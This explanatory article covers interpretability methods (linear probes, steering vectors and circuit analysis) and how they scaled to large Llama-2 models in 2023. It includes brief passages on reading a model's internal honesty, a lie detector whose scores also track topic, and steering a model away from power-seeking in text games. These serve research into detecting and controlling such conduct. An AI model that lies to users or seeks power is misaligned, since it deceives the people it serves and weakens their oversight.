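# Why probes and steering vectors reached large language models before circuit analysis

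## What do probes, steering vectors and circuit analysis each do?

A large language model is a neural network trained on a large amount of text to predict how a text continues. Engineers design the training procedure, but training sets the billions of numbers, called parameters, that determine the model's behaviour, and nobody writes down what those numbers mean. Interpretability is the study of what such a network has learned and why it behaves as it does.

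With probes and steering vectors, interpretability researchers choose a concept, such as truth, and look for it in the numbers the model computes. With circuit analysis, they start from the model's parts and work out how those parts produce a behaviour. By October 2023 researchers were running probes on open models with 70 billion parameters, while most circuit studies used models hundreds of times smaller. To judge why, we first need to know what each method does, which we can show with one false sentence about Chicago.

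### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts a text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers. A stack of layers then works on these vectors. Every layer computes updates and adds them to what is already there, so the vector above a token is a running sum. Researchers call this sum the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write one layer as follows, leaving out some rescaling steps:

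$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$, and the two added terms come from the layer's attention heads and its MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer. Attention heads work in parallel and move information between tokens. Each head computes a weight for each available token and copies in a weighted mixture of their information. The MLP layer processes each token's vector separately, and much of the recall of stored facts seems to happen in the MLP layers. Because each component's output is added, the residual stream at any depth equals the original token vector plus the outputs of all components so far, so it makes sense to ask what one head contributed.

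Probes, steering vectors and circuit analysis all work on activations, which are the numbers a model computes while it processes a text, such as the residual stream at a token or the output of one attention head. Unlike the model's parameters, activations change from one text to the next.

### Reading falsehood off the activations

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) first used activation patching to find where in the model the verdict on a statement's truth forms. Their prompt gave two statements about cities, each labelled TRUE or FALSE, then "The city of Chicago is in Canada", followed by "This statement is:". They ran the same prompt with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago", which makes the statement true, and stored the activations. They then reran the false version many times, each time replacing the activation for one token at one layer with the stored one, and measured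 how far the output moved towards TRUE.

Three groups of activations mattered in Llama-2-13B, Meta's 13-billion-parameter model. One probably held the identity of the city, and another, at the end of the prompt, already held the answer. The third was between them, above the last word of the statement and its full stop, and Marks and Tegmark guessed that it encodes whether the statement is true.

A probe tests that guess. The researcher collects many statements of the form "The city of X is in Y", labels each one true or false, runs them through the model and records the activation above the full stop. A simple classifier then learns to predict the label from the activation. In the simplest version the researcher averages the activations of the true statements ($\mu^+$) and of the false ones ($\mu^-$), and takes the difference as the direction of truth:

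$$\theta = \mu^+ - \mu^-, \qquad p(x) = \sigma(\theta^{\top} x)$$

For a new activation $x$, the product $\theta^{\top}x$ measures how far it lies along that direction, and $\sigma$ maps the result to a number between 0 and 1. If the probe works, the Chicago sentence gets a low number. The probe's only output is this number, which is a prediction about the text based on the model's internal activations.

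Probing needs labelled data, so, as Sharkey, Batson and colleagues point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), it can only find concepts that someone was already looking for and has defined precisely enough to build a good dataset. Even with good data, a probe may learn something that only correlates with the concept. For example, true statements about cities tend to pair names that often appear together in text, as Chicago and the United States do more than Chicago and Canada. A probe could detect that association instead of truth. Marks and Tegmark therefore added negated statements such as "The city of Chicago is not in Canada", which is true although its names appear together less often. Probes trained on both kinds of statement generalized better to other topics.

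Sharkey and colleagues stress that a probe detects only a correlation, so it can succeed on activations that have no causal connection with the model's output.

### Pushing the model towards "true"

A steering vector is the same kind of direction, used to change the model's activations. While the model processes the Chicago sentence, the researcher adds $\theta$ to the activations at the end of the statement, and the remaining layers compute from the changed values. As the online primer *An Introduction to Representation Engineering* explains, this changes neither the prompt nor the model's weights. If the direction matters to the model's computation, the output should shift from FALSE towards TRUE.

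Marks and Tegmark ran this test on statements about Spanish vocabulary, such as "The Spanish word 'fruta' means 'goat'", to see whether a direction learned from statements about cities would carry over. They scaled $\theta$ so that, as measured by the probe, it turns the average false statement into the average true one. A score of 0 means no effect, and 1 means that the model labels false statements TRUE as confidently as it labels true ones. In Llama-2-13B, the difference-in-means direction scored 0.77. A direction found by logistic regression, the usual way of fitting a linear probe, scored 0.13 with the same training data. The two probes classified the statements about equally well, so a direction can evidently be good for classifying statements and have little effect when used for steering.

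A steering vector can come from contrasting examples as well as from labels. In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) named the programme of reading and changing high-level concepts as directions in activations. To find a direction for honesty, they give the model pairs of prompts, one calling for honesty and one not, and record the activations while it processes the response. They subtract one set from the other and take the direction along which the differences vary most, which they call the reading vector $v$. Between 5 and 128 examples are typically enough. They can then steer the model by simply adding or subtracting this vector, $R' = R \pm v$, where $R$ is the original activation. They also compute a fresh contrast for each input, which steers better but requires extra runs of the model.

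Steering gives better causal evidence than a probe does, because the model's behaviour changes when the researcher moves the activation. It doesn't show how the model originally reached its judgement about Chicago.

### Finding the parts that do the work

Circuit analysis, a branch of mechanistic interpretability, addresses that last question. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) defines the wider field as reverse engineering a network's computations into algorithms and concepts that people can understand. A circuit is a small part of the model's computation, made of components and their connections, that accounts for a behaviour. For the Chicago sentence, an analyst would look for the components that retrieve the country Chicago is actually in, those that combine that fact with the word "Canada", and those that detect the mismatch.

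Sharkey and colleagues describe the usual procedure for circuit analysis. The researcher picks a task the model can do and a dataset that exercises it, then decides what to treat as the model's parts, most often attention heads and MLP layers. Patching shows which parts and connections matter for the task. The researcher then guesses what each part does, tests the guess with an experiment, and repeats this slow process until the explanation holds up. Finally, the researcher checks the circuit for three properties: faithfulness (how closely the circuit alone matches the whole model's behaviour), minimality (whether all its parts are necessary), and completeness (whether it includes everything important). A person must therefore supply a task and a way to measure success, and much of the work comes after that.

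Ni, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking and Understanding Compositional Relational Reasoning of LLMs*, did something close to this for true/false judgements in Vicuna-33B, a chat model with 60 layers of 52 heads each. Their tasks are a little harder than the Chicago sentence. In one type, a short text says which city attracts which person, and the model must judge whether a given person wants to visit a city in a given country, so it has to combine the text with its own knowledge of geography. The researchers traced the "Yes" or "No" back to the MLP in layer 36, and then to four attention heads in layers 14 and 15. Two of these heads respond when the information behind the claim matches the information retrieved from the text, and the other two respond when it doesn't. When the researchers found the corresponding heads in Vicuna-7B and forced them to respond correctly, average accuracy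 rose by 17%.

The same heads might also handle a bare fact about Chicago. Ni and colleagues fed the activations of the four heads to a small classifier, which sorted statements from Marks and Tegmark's data into true and false with about 86% accuracy. But that test is itself a probe, with a probe's weaknesses. The circuit is also incomplete. The published diagrams omit minor branches, and the researchers chose by hand which path to follow at each step because they found it hard to make the automatic methods work at that size.

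For an account with nothing missing one has to go to a toy model. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, trained a transformer with a single layer on artificial "facts", in a world where every subject has exactly one attribute and true statements come in the company of other true statements. Put the Chicago sentence into their scheme, and pretend that Toronto is Canada's only city. Once the layer has processed both "Chicago" and "Canada", the residual stream contains the sum

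$$-\alpha_1[\text{Chicago}] + \alpha_2[\text{Toronto}] + \beta_1[\text{United States}] - \beta_2[\text{Canada}]$$

where each bracket stands for a vector at right angles to the others and the coefficients are positive. The model has subtracted the city it was given and added the city that would fit the stated country; it has also added the true country and subtracted the stated one. For "Toronto is in Canada" the same recipe gives $(\alpha_2-\alpha_1)[\text{Toronto}] + (\beta_1-\beta_2)[\text{Canada}]$, and most of it cancels. The squared length of the sum is smaller by $2\alpha_1\alpha_2 + 2\beta_1\beta_2$ for a true statement than for a false one.

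At the end of the layer, a rescaling step divides the vector by its own length. This turns the difference in length into a difference in direction, which a linear probe can detect. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that without the rescaling, no linear probe could separate true from false at that point in their model. The rescaling also makes the toy model's prediction of the next fact more confident after a true statement.

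Circuit analysis aims for this sort of explanation, which accounts for the direction as well as finding it. Ravfogel and colleagues present their mechanism as one concrete way a truth direction could arise. Whether a large model does anything similar with Chicago is a separate question.

### Top-down and bottom-up

Zou and colleagues call their own approach top-down and circuit analysis bottom-up, a contrast they take from cognitive neuroscience. The Sherringtonian view, named after the physiologist Charles Sherrington, explains cognition through connections between individual neurons arranged in circuits. The Hopfieldian view, named after the physicist John Hopfield, explains it through spaces of representations that whole populations of neurons realise together, and treats the connections between particular neurons as secondary. Zou and colleagues hold that the Sherringtonian view has explained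 simple mechanisms well and complex phenomena poorly, and they expect the same of circuit-based explanations of neural networks.

The analogy is suggestive but not decisive. Neuroscientists have not settled the matter. A 2023 CCN conference session, *Reconciling the dichotomy between Sherringtonian and Hopfieldian views on neural computations*, brought proponents of the Hopfieldian view together with other researchers to work on this split.

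Sharkey and colleagues distinguish bottom-up work, which "identifies the roles of network components", from concept-based work, which "identifies network components for given roles". The difference is whether the researcher starts with a component or with a role.

Studies often combine top-down and bottom-up work, so these labels describe where a study begins better than they describe everything it contains. *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023) starts with a concept chosen in advance, truthfulness, and trains a separate probe on every attention head. Many heads did no better than chance and a small share stood out, so a top-down question produced a map of components. Marks and Tegmark used patching, a standard circuit analysis tool, to decide where to put their probes. Sharkey and colleagues observe that circuit analysis itself starts with a top-down step, because a person decides what counts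 as the task.

### Directions, and too many of them

Adding a vector for truth only makes sense if a vector can represent truth. Under the linear representation hypothesis, a concept corresponds to a direction $\phi$ in the space of activations, so $\phi^{\top}h$ measures how strongly the concept is present in an activation $h$, and adding a multiple of $\phi$ turns it up or down. The weak form of the hypothesis is that this holds for some concepts, while the strong form is that it holds for all of them and that an activation is approximately a weighted sum of such directions. The success of linear probes and steering vectors supports the weak form. Barez and colleagues treat the hypothesis as a useful approximation and list counterexamples, including features that interact in nonlinear ways. Linear probes and steering vectors depend on the hypothesis directly, but a circuit analysis whose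 parts are whole attention heads can largely do without it.

The superposition hypothesis is that a model stores many more concepts than its activations have dimensions. The directions that represent these concepts cannot all be at right angles to one another, but a space of several thousand dimensions has room for a very large number that nearly are. If this is right (it remains a hypothesis for large models), a single neuron takes part in representing many unrelated concepts, which makes it a bad unit for a circuit. One response is to use sparse autoencoders, networks trained to split activations into a few recognisable features at a time. Superposition is less of a problem for someone looking for a single direction, but steering one concept will also move others that overlap with it, as *Open Challenges in Representation Engineering* notes. Overlap may also be why logistic regression steered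 so badly in Llama-2-13B. Marks and Tegmark argue that it tilts its direction away from truth, which avoids interference from neighbouring features.

### What "large" measures

In this literature, a large model is one with many parameters. The smallest GPT-2, which circuit researchers often study, has 117 million, and the largest Llama-2 has 70 billion, about 600 times as many. Parameter count is a fair guide to how much memory and arithmetic a model needs, but a much worse guide to how hard the model is to interpret.

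Bigger models can be easier to probe. Marks and Tegmark found that in Llama-2-7B, comparisons such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" clustered by surface details, such as whether the word "eighty" appeared. In the 13-billion-parameter version, true and false statements separated clearly, but in opposite directions for "larger than" and "smaller than". The two directions lined up only in the 70-billion-parameter version.

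How hard it is to find a circuit depends a good deal on the behaviour. Barez and colleagues note that most circuit methods explain the choice of one token, and that behaviour unfolding over a long answer is far harder to isolate, whatever the size of the model. Published circuit studies also use simple tasks, which researchers picked because they are easy to define and study. A simple task in a big model might well be easier to analyse than a messy one in a small model. In practice, task difficulty and model size are hard to separate, because researchers can only look for the circuit behind a hard task in a model that can do it, and such models tend to be big. Ni and colleagues chose Vicuna-33B because it did their tasks well enough to be worth studying and was still small enough for them to analyse.

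## What did probes and steering vectors show on large models in 2023?

The best-known probing papers on large open models appeared in October 2023. Three papers that month reported that linear probes could recover a city's location, the truth of a statement or the right answer to a trick question from the activations of Llama-2 models. Two of them tested the largest Llama-2 model, which has 70 billion parameters. Linear probes had already been applied to even bigger models, though, and most steering experiments in 2023 used smaller ones.

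### Probes before Llama-2

Linear probes come from work on image classifiers. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, took a trained network, left it unchanged, and at every layer $k$ fitted a linear classifier to the activations $h_k$:

$$f_k(h_k) = \mathrm{softmax}(W h_k + b)$$

The weights $W$ and $b$ belong to the probe, and softmax turns its scores into probabilities for the possible labels. Alain and Bengio compared their probes to thermometers that measure the temperature at many points at once. In ResNet-50, an image classifier of about 25 million parameters, the probes' error fell almost steadily with depth, from 99% at the input to 31% after the last block. Fitting a probe is a convex problem, so any local optimum is also a global one. The procedure uses only the network's activations and doesn't depend on the network's size.

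In language models, much of the later work looked for truth. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, showed that one can find a candidate truth direction without any labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search, takes a yes-or-no question and answers it both ways, which gives two statements $x^+$ and $x^-$, one of them true. The researchers record the activations for both. They subtract from each activation the average for its own group, so that the probe cannot simply detect the words "Yes" and "No". Then they fit a linear probe $p$ that makes the following sum as small as possible, averaged over all questions:

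$$\big[p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\big]^2 + \min\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\}^2$$

The first term of the loss is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. The second keeps the probe from assigning 0.5 to everything. It is 0.01 for probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and 0.25 when both are 0.5. On ten datasets the method reached an average accuracy of 71.2%, compared with 67.2% for the models' own calibrated answers and 83.7% for logistic regression with labels. Putting wrongly answered questions before the prompt lowered the accuracy of one model's answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, but did not lower the probe's accuracy on the same model.

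Burns and colleagues used six models (RoBERTa, DeBERTa, GPT-J, T5, UnifiedQA and T0), none larger than about 11 billion parameters. In early 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained truth probes on models of about 7 billion parameters, and *Inference-Time Intervention* used a LLaMA model of the same size. Generalization was already a worry. Marks and Tegmark report that Azaria and Mitchell's probes failed on statements containing the word "not".

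Other researchers had meanwhile worked with models far above 50 billion parameters, for different purposes. In January 2022, Neelakantan, Xu and colleagues reported linear probes on a model with 175 billion parameters in *Text and Code Embeddings by Contrastive Pre-Training*. They started from OpenAI's GPT models and trained them further so that neighbouring pieces of text would get similar vectors. Then they fitted linear classifiers to the last layer's activation at the end of a text, for instance to tell whether a film review was positive. The extra training was meant to produce vectors useful for such tasks, so this was an easier setting than a model that has only learned to predict text.

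*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) describes a borderline case of probing in a 52-billion-parameter model. The researchers added an output to the model and trained it to predict, from a question alone, whether the model would answer correctly. At test time this output works much like a probe. But a probe in the strict sense leaves the model unchanged, and the researchers fine-tuned the entire model along with the new output, so the activations could change to suit the readout.

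*BLOOM* (2022) describes an open multilingual model with 176 billion parameters. It includes logistic-regression probes at each layer of the unmodified model for 38 grammatical properties in 17 languages, such as whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. The paper was revised in 2023, so the probes may be slightly more recent than 2022. *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning* (2022) also studied a very large model, OPT-66B, but it measured how important each of the 4,608 attention heads is, which is closer to circuit analysis than to probing.

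Linear probes worked on models of this size well before Llama-2 existed. The papers of October 2023 were new in that they probed for facts and truth instead of grammar or sentiment, used ordinary language models without retraining them, and did much more to find out what the probes had picked up.

### A map of the world in Llama-2-70B

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) tried to extract a literal map from a language model. They collected nearly 187,000 names and headlines in six datasets. Three contain places and their coordinates, with one dataset each for the world, the United States and New York City. The other three contain historical figures with their year of death; songs, films and books with their release dates; and *New York Times* headlines with their publication dates.

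They ran each name through the model and saved the residual stream above its last token. For a given layer this yields a matrix $A$, with one row per name and one column for each number in the residual stream (4,096 columns in the smallest Llama-2 and 8,192 in the largest). A second matrix $Y$ contains the true latitudes and longitudes, or the dates. The probe is the matrix of weights $\hat{W}$ that best predicts $Y$ from $A$, subject to a penalty on large weights:

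$$\hat{W} = \arg\min_W \|Y - AW\|_2^2 + \lambda\|W\|_2^2 = (A^\top A + \lambda I)^{-1}A^\top Y$$

This is ridge regression. The penalty $\lambda$ keeps the probe from fitting chance patterns in the training names, and Gurnee and Tegmark set its strength by checking predictions for names left out of the fit. The expression on the right gives $\hat{W}$ directly, without a training loop. Multiplying Chicago's activation by $\hat{W}$ gives the city's predicted coordinates, which should be near 42 degrees north and 88 degrees west if the probe is accurate.

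Gurnee and Tegmark trained about 900 probes, one for each of the six datasets at every layer of the three Llama-2 models. In each model, the predictions improved through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. The table gives the $R^2$ of the probes at 60% of the models' depth. $R^2$ is the share of the variation in the true positions or dates that a probe accounts for, measured here on names it was not trained on. The last column gives the results of a nonlinear probe, a small neural network with 256 neurons, for comparison.

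| Dataset | 7B | 13B | 70B | 70B, nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 0.881 | 0.896 | 0.911 | 0.926 |
| US places | 0.799 | 0.825 | 0.864 | 0.869 |
| New York places | 0.219 | 0.237 | 0.359 | 0.312 |
| Historical figures | 0.785 | 0.804 | 0.835 | 0.839 |
| Songs, films and books | 0.788 | 0.806 | 0.885 | 0.884 |
| Headlines | 0.564 | 0.645 | 0.746 | 0.739 |

The nonlinear probe hardly helps. In the 70-billion-parameter model it scores at most 0.015 higher than the linear probe, and on three of the six datasets it scores slightly lower. If the model stored coordinates nonlinearly, the nonlinear probe should have done clearly better. New York is hard for all the probes, probably because most of its entries are obscure (the dataset includes schools, bridges and public housing).

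Asking the model for a place's latitude and longitude before naming it made almost no difference to the predictions. Putting ten random tokens before the name made the predictions noticeably worse, which surprised Gurnee and Tegmark.

A high $R^2$ does not yet prove that the model has a map. Suppose the activations only record which country a place is in, and that each country $c$ has its own direction $\phi_c$ of length one, at right angles to all the others. Then a probe can use the latitude weights

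$$w = \sum_c \mathrm{lat}(c)\,\phi_c$$

where $\mathrm{lat}(c)$ is the latitude of the middle of the country. Every place in Canada would get the same, roughly correct latitude. The model would know nothing about geography beyond the list of countries, and the map would be in the probe, which got it from the labels.

Gurnee and Tegmark tested whether the probe relied on one weight per country by leaving a whole country out of the training data and then using the probe to predict where its cities are. A probe that relied on such weights would have none for the missing country. They measured the result by proximity error. For Chicago, this is the fraction of all places whose predicted position is closer to the real Chicago than Chicago's own predicted position is. Random guessing gives 0.5. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the average error was 0.071 when the country was in the training data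 and 0.164 when it was not. Leaving out a whole borough of New York raised the error from 0.262 to 0.433, which is not far from chance. The effect on dates was much smaller. Leaving out an entire century raised the error for historical figures only from 0.115 to 0.119.

The probes usually put countries left out of their training data in the right relative position but at the wrong coordinates. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model has learned something spatial and that the probe memorizes how to convert it into human coordinates, but they concede that a hierarchy of features for regions of various sizes could produce the same result. They also found individual neurons whose activity tracks location or date. These neurons weren't trained on the probes' labels, so whatever they encode comes from the model's own training.

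### When a truth direction is partly something else

Marks and Tegmark published the first version of their paper in the same month, with results for two 13-billion-parameter models, LLaMA-13B and Llama-2-13B. They added results for Llama-2-70B in an August 2024 revision.

Their main datasets contain deliberately mundane statements: 1,496 about cities, 354 about the meanings of Spanish words, and 1,980 each of the forms "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y". They also include negated versions of the city and Spanish-word statements. The researchers train a probe on one dataset and test it on the rest.

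The basic probe is the difference in means, $\theta = \mu^+ - \mu^-$, that we met with the Chicago sentence. For new statements of the same kind as the training data, Marks and Tegmark use a corrected version:

$$p(x) = \sigma(\theta^\top \Sigma^{-1} x)$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, which describes how the activations of true statements scatter around their average and those of false statements around theirs. Multiplying by its inverse gives less weight to directions in which statements vary a lot for reasons unrelated to truth. Given enough data and equal scatter in both groups, logistic regression finds the direction $\Sigma^{-1}\theta$. The factor $\Sigma^{-1}$ therefore tilts logistic regression's direction away from $\theta$, which made it steer so badly in Llama-2-13B.

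Probes often transferred well. In LLaMA-13B, probes trained only on number comparisons classified the Spanish statements as true or false with over 92% accuracy. Because true statements tend to be likely text, Marks and Tegmark tested whether the probes were only detecting likelihood. They trained other probes on text that makes no factual claims and ends in either the most likely token or the hundredth most likely. These probes did poorly on the negated statements, where the true version is often the less likely one, so truth probes must be using something besides likelihood.

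But a probe trained on one dataset could fail badly on its opposite. In LLaMA-13B, the truth direction for statements about cities was roughly perpendicular to the one for their negations. The directions for the two number comparisons were roughly opposite, so a probe trained on one would classify true statements in the other as false.

The explanation that best fits Marks and Tegmark's results is that each of these directions is a mixture of truth and some other feature that happens to correlate with it. For the numbers, this could be whether the first number is the bigger one. That goes with truth in "x is larger than y" and with falsehood in "x is smaller than y". Let $t$ be the direction of truth and $f$ the direction of the other feature, at right angles and equally long, and let $c$ be the strength of the second relative to the first. The two datasets then produce the directions $t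 + cf$ and $t - cf$. The cosine of the angle between them is

$$\cos\angle(t+cf,\; t-cf) = \frac{1-c^2}{1+c^2}$$

If $c$ is 1, the two directions are at right angles, like those for the city statements. If $c$ is large, they are nearly opposite, like those for the number comparisons at 13 billion parameters. If $c$ is small, they nearly coincide, as Marks and Tegmark later found for the number comparisons in Llama-2-70B. The formula also suggests that training on a dataset together with its opposite should cancel $f$ and leave $t$, and this improved transfer in the experiments.

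### Truthfulness from contrasting prompts

Zou and colleagues went to 70 billion parameters straight away. To find a concept such as truthfulness, they put each example text into a template that asks about "the amount of truthfulness" in it, and record the activation $a_i$ at the last token of the template, where the model is about to answer. They then pair the examples up and compute the differences $a_i - a_j$. The reading vector is the first principal component of these differences, meaning the direction along which they vary most:

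$$v = \arg\max_{\|v\|=1} \mathrm{Var}\big(v^\top (a_i - a_j)\big)$$

As with the difference in means, the product $v^\top a$ gives the score of a new text.

For honesty, the researchers create the contrast with opposite instructions. They get one pair for every token of the response and flip the sign of every second difference. They probably flip the signs because principal component analysis normally subtracts the average first, which would remove the contrast they want to find if all the differences pointed the same way.

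Zou and colleagues call this method unsupervised because the direction comes from unlabelled examples. It still needs a few labelled examples to choose which layer to read from and to determine which end of the direction means "true", since the sign of a principal component is arbitrary. One version used 25 labelled examples for both purposes, and another used five.

The main test was TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The standard way to score its multiple-choice version is to check which answer the model assigns the highest probability. Zou and colleagues compared this with two other methods. One was a prompting baseline, in which they asked the model to rate each answer's truthfulness by choosing among seven expressions, then converted its choice into a number between −1 and 1. The other used the reading vector, which they derived from three different sets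 of examples.

| Llama-2 chat model | Standard scoring | Prompting baseline | Reading vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 31.0% | 32.2% | 55.0–58.9% |
| 13B | 35.9% | 50.3% | 49.6–54.2% |
| 70B | 29.9% | 59.2% | 65.9–69.8% |

In the biggest model, accuracy rises from 29.9% to 69.8%. Zou and colleagues conclude that the model has a consistent internal concept of truth and that its wrong answers are largely dishonest, since they deviate from that concept. This seems too strong, because the prompting baseline accounts for 29 points of the 40-point gain, and reading the activations adds about 11. Also, standard scoring measures how likely an answer is as text. A popular misconception is likely text, so a low score may just mean that the question was a poor way of finding out what the model had learned. The reading vector's contribution is clearest at 7 billion parameters, where asking the model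 directly hardly helped and the vector added more than 20 points.

How little data this took is perhaps more impressive. The second set contained only five questions with answers of varying truthfulness, which Llama-2-13B had written. In the 70-billion-parameter model, it did as well as any other set.

Zou and colleagues also built a simple lie detector by adding up honesty scores over the middle 20 layers, and tried it on Vicuna-33B. Using the underlying vector, they could classify with over 90% accuracy whether the model had been instructed to be honest or dishonest. In longer texts, the detector reacted to lies and hallucinations, but also when the model merely discussed what might happen if it lied. A similar detector for immorality reacted to the words "use the gun" in harmless text. Both detectors seem to partly track a topic as well as the behaviour they were meant to detect.

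### Steering mostly stayed below 70 billion

*Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025), a survey, treats reading a representation and steering with it as separate steps. In 2023, researchers usually did the steering on a smaller model than the reading.

For a steering vector $v$ at layer $\ell$, the change to the residual stream is

$$h'_\ell = h_\ell + \alpha v$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the strength and may be negative. To take a concept out instead, Zou and colleagues subtract whatever part of the activation $R$ lies along $v$:

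$$R' = R - \frac{R^\top v}{\|v\|^2}\,v$$

Here the contrast vector is computed afresh for each input, from prompts for a truthful and an untruthful answer. When several layers are edited, the earliest is edited first, because a change in one layer alters the activations in all later layers.

The steering studies of 2023 differ mainly in where the vector comes from. *Activation Addition* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) used the difference between a single pair of prompts, and worked mostly with GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. *Inference-Time Intervention* shifted the outputs of selected attention heads in 7-billion-parameter LLaMA models. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Rimsky, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) averaged the differences over many pairs of prompts, and used models with up to 13 billion parameters.

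The exception is *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* by Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), which tested models as large as Llama-2-70B. They gave the model prompts demonstrating a task, such as naming the opposite of a word, and averaged the outputs of a few attention heads over those prompts. Adding the sum of these averages to the residual stream on a new prompt made the model perform the task without any demonstration. Steering therefore worked at 70 billion parameters in 2023, but it conveyed only a simple task, and the researchers first had to find the heads by patching, a tool from circuit analysis.

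Zou and colleagues read truthfulness at 70 billion parameters but report their steering results on TruthfulQA for 7 and 13 billion only:

| Llama-2 chat model | No steering | Activation addition | Reading vector | Contrast vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 31.0% | 33.7% | 34.1% | 47.9% |
| 13B | 35.9% | 38.8% | 42.4% | 54.0% |

All of these are scores under the standard method, so the steering changed the probabilities the model assigned to the answers. Adding one fixed vector raised the scores modestly. The contrast vector raised them by 17 to 18 points but required more than three times the computation per answer. To avoid that added computation, Zou and colleagues also fine-tuned a small set of extra weights to imitate the contrast vector's effect, which gave scores of 42.3% and 47.5%.

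The same fine-tuning method also steered models playing text adventures from the MACHIAVELLI benchmark, which scores how much power a player seeks and how immorally it acts. Steering the 13-billion-parameter model away from power-seeking and immorality lowered its power score from 105.4 to 99.9 and its immorality score from 96.6 to 92.4. These shifts are small, but the reward it collected in the games did not fall.

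Gurnee and Tegmark probed all three Llama-2 models but ran one of their main interventions on the smallest. They prompted it with the name of a song, film or book and its creator, followed by "was written in 19". They then set a single neuron that tracks dates to various fixed values, which was enough to change the decade the model predicted.

Logistic regression, which steered badly for truth, steered no better for another concept. In one experiment on the 13-billion-parameter chat model, Zou and colleagues looked for a direction that distinguishes pleasant from unpleasant scenarios. Logistic regression gave the most accurate classifier of all the methods they tried, but moving the activations along its direction had little or no effect on what the model wrote. The difference in means did best overall.

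### Were larger models easier to read?

Results for places and dates suggest that probes work better on larger models. $R^2$ rises from 7 to 13 to 70 billion parameters on all of Gurnee and Tegmark's datasets, with the largest gains on the New York and headlines datasets, where the small models did worst. A 2021 study had found only limited geographical knowledge in language models, which Gurnee and Tegmark attribute to the size of its largest model, 345 million parameters.

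Factors other than parameter count also matter. Gurnee and Tegmark also probed the Pythia models, which have between 160 million and 6.9 billion parameters. The probes recovered coordinates and dates much less accurately from these than from the Llama-2 models, even though the largest Pythia is almost as big as the smallest Llama-2. Gurnee and Tegmark suspect the reason is that Pythia was trained on less text, 300 billion tokens compared with 2 trillion for Llama-2. A larger model also has a wider residual stream, which gives the probe more weights. The improvement with size disappears in the harder test, which leaves out whole countries. There the error is 0.170 in the 7-billion-parameter model, 0.156 in the middle one and 0.164 in the largest. Bigger models seem to encode more places more precisely, but their maps don't seem any easier to extend to a country the probe has never seen.

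The evidence on truth is stronger, although it came later. In their revised paper, Marks and Tegmark found that truth probes transfer better between datasets in larger models, and that the effects of their interventions grew even more with model size. They took directions learned from two kinds of number comparison and used them to steer judgements about Spanish words. On their scale, where 1 is a complete reversal, the difference in means scored 0.26 in Llama-2-13B and 0.66 in Llama-2-70B for turning "false" into "true", and 0.53 and 1.03 for turning "true" into "false". Logistic regression had little effect in the smaller model, at 0.07 and 0.13, but reached 0.54 and 1.02 in the larger one.

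Marks and Tegmark take this to mean that larger models represent more general concepts that quite different kinds of statements share. On this reading, the direction a probe finds in a larger model contains more of the truth direction $t$ and less of $f$.

Two of their results don't fit so well. A direction learned from the city statements alone became less effective at turning "false" into "true" as model size increased, falling from 0.77 to 0.58. The direction learned from likely and unlikely text, which is a poor guide to truth, scored 0.68 in the largest model. Marks and Tegmark point out that truth and likelihood are closely correlated in the Spanish statements, but say they cannot fully explain this score. All these statements are short and uncontroversial. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) dispute that there is a shared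 truth direction across a wider range of tasks.

In earlier work on very large models, Neelakantan and colleagues found that the average accuracy of their linear classifiers rose with model size, from 88.4% at 300 million parameters to 89.9% at 1.2 billion, 90.9% at 6 billion and 91.8% at 175 billion. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, predictions of whether the model knows an answer also generalized better to new kinds of question as the models grew, but the models were fine-tuned, so this result does not only reflect information that was already there to be read.

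*BLOOM* reports the opposite result. The researchers ran the same grammatical tests on a version with 1.7 billion parameters, and it matched or beat the 176-billion-parameter model in 16 of the 17 languages. In Chinese, for example, the small model scored 0.66 and the large one 0.50, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The overall difference was statistically significant. The scores are averages over all layers, so the large model's best layer may still have scored higher, but they show that more parameters don't always make a model easier to read.

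The effect of model size probably depends on the property being probed. A model with 1.7 billion parameters can already distinguish singular from plural subjects, so a larger model may have little room to improve. Few models of that size encode the location of a particular New York school, and a probe cannot recover information the model has not learned.

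## What happened when circuit analysis was tried on a 70-billion-parameter model?

In July 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind published a circuit analysis of Chinchilla, the company's 70-billion-parameter model. They found the components near the output that produce its answers to multiple-choice questions, but they could only partly explain what those components compute. The standard for comparison at the time was a circuit in GPT-2 small, which has 117 million parameters.

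### The standard set by GPT-2 small

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The correct next word is "Mary", the indirect object, and a simple rule for finding it is to choose the name that occurs only once.

A language model's last step gives every token a score, called a logit, and softmax turns these scores into probabilities. Wang and colleagues measured GPT-2 small's performance by subtracting the logit of "John" from the logit of "Mary" and averaging the result over many sentences of this kind. The average was 3.56. A difference of that size makes "Mary" about 35 times as likely as "John".

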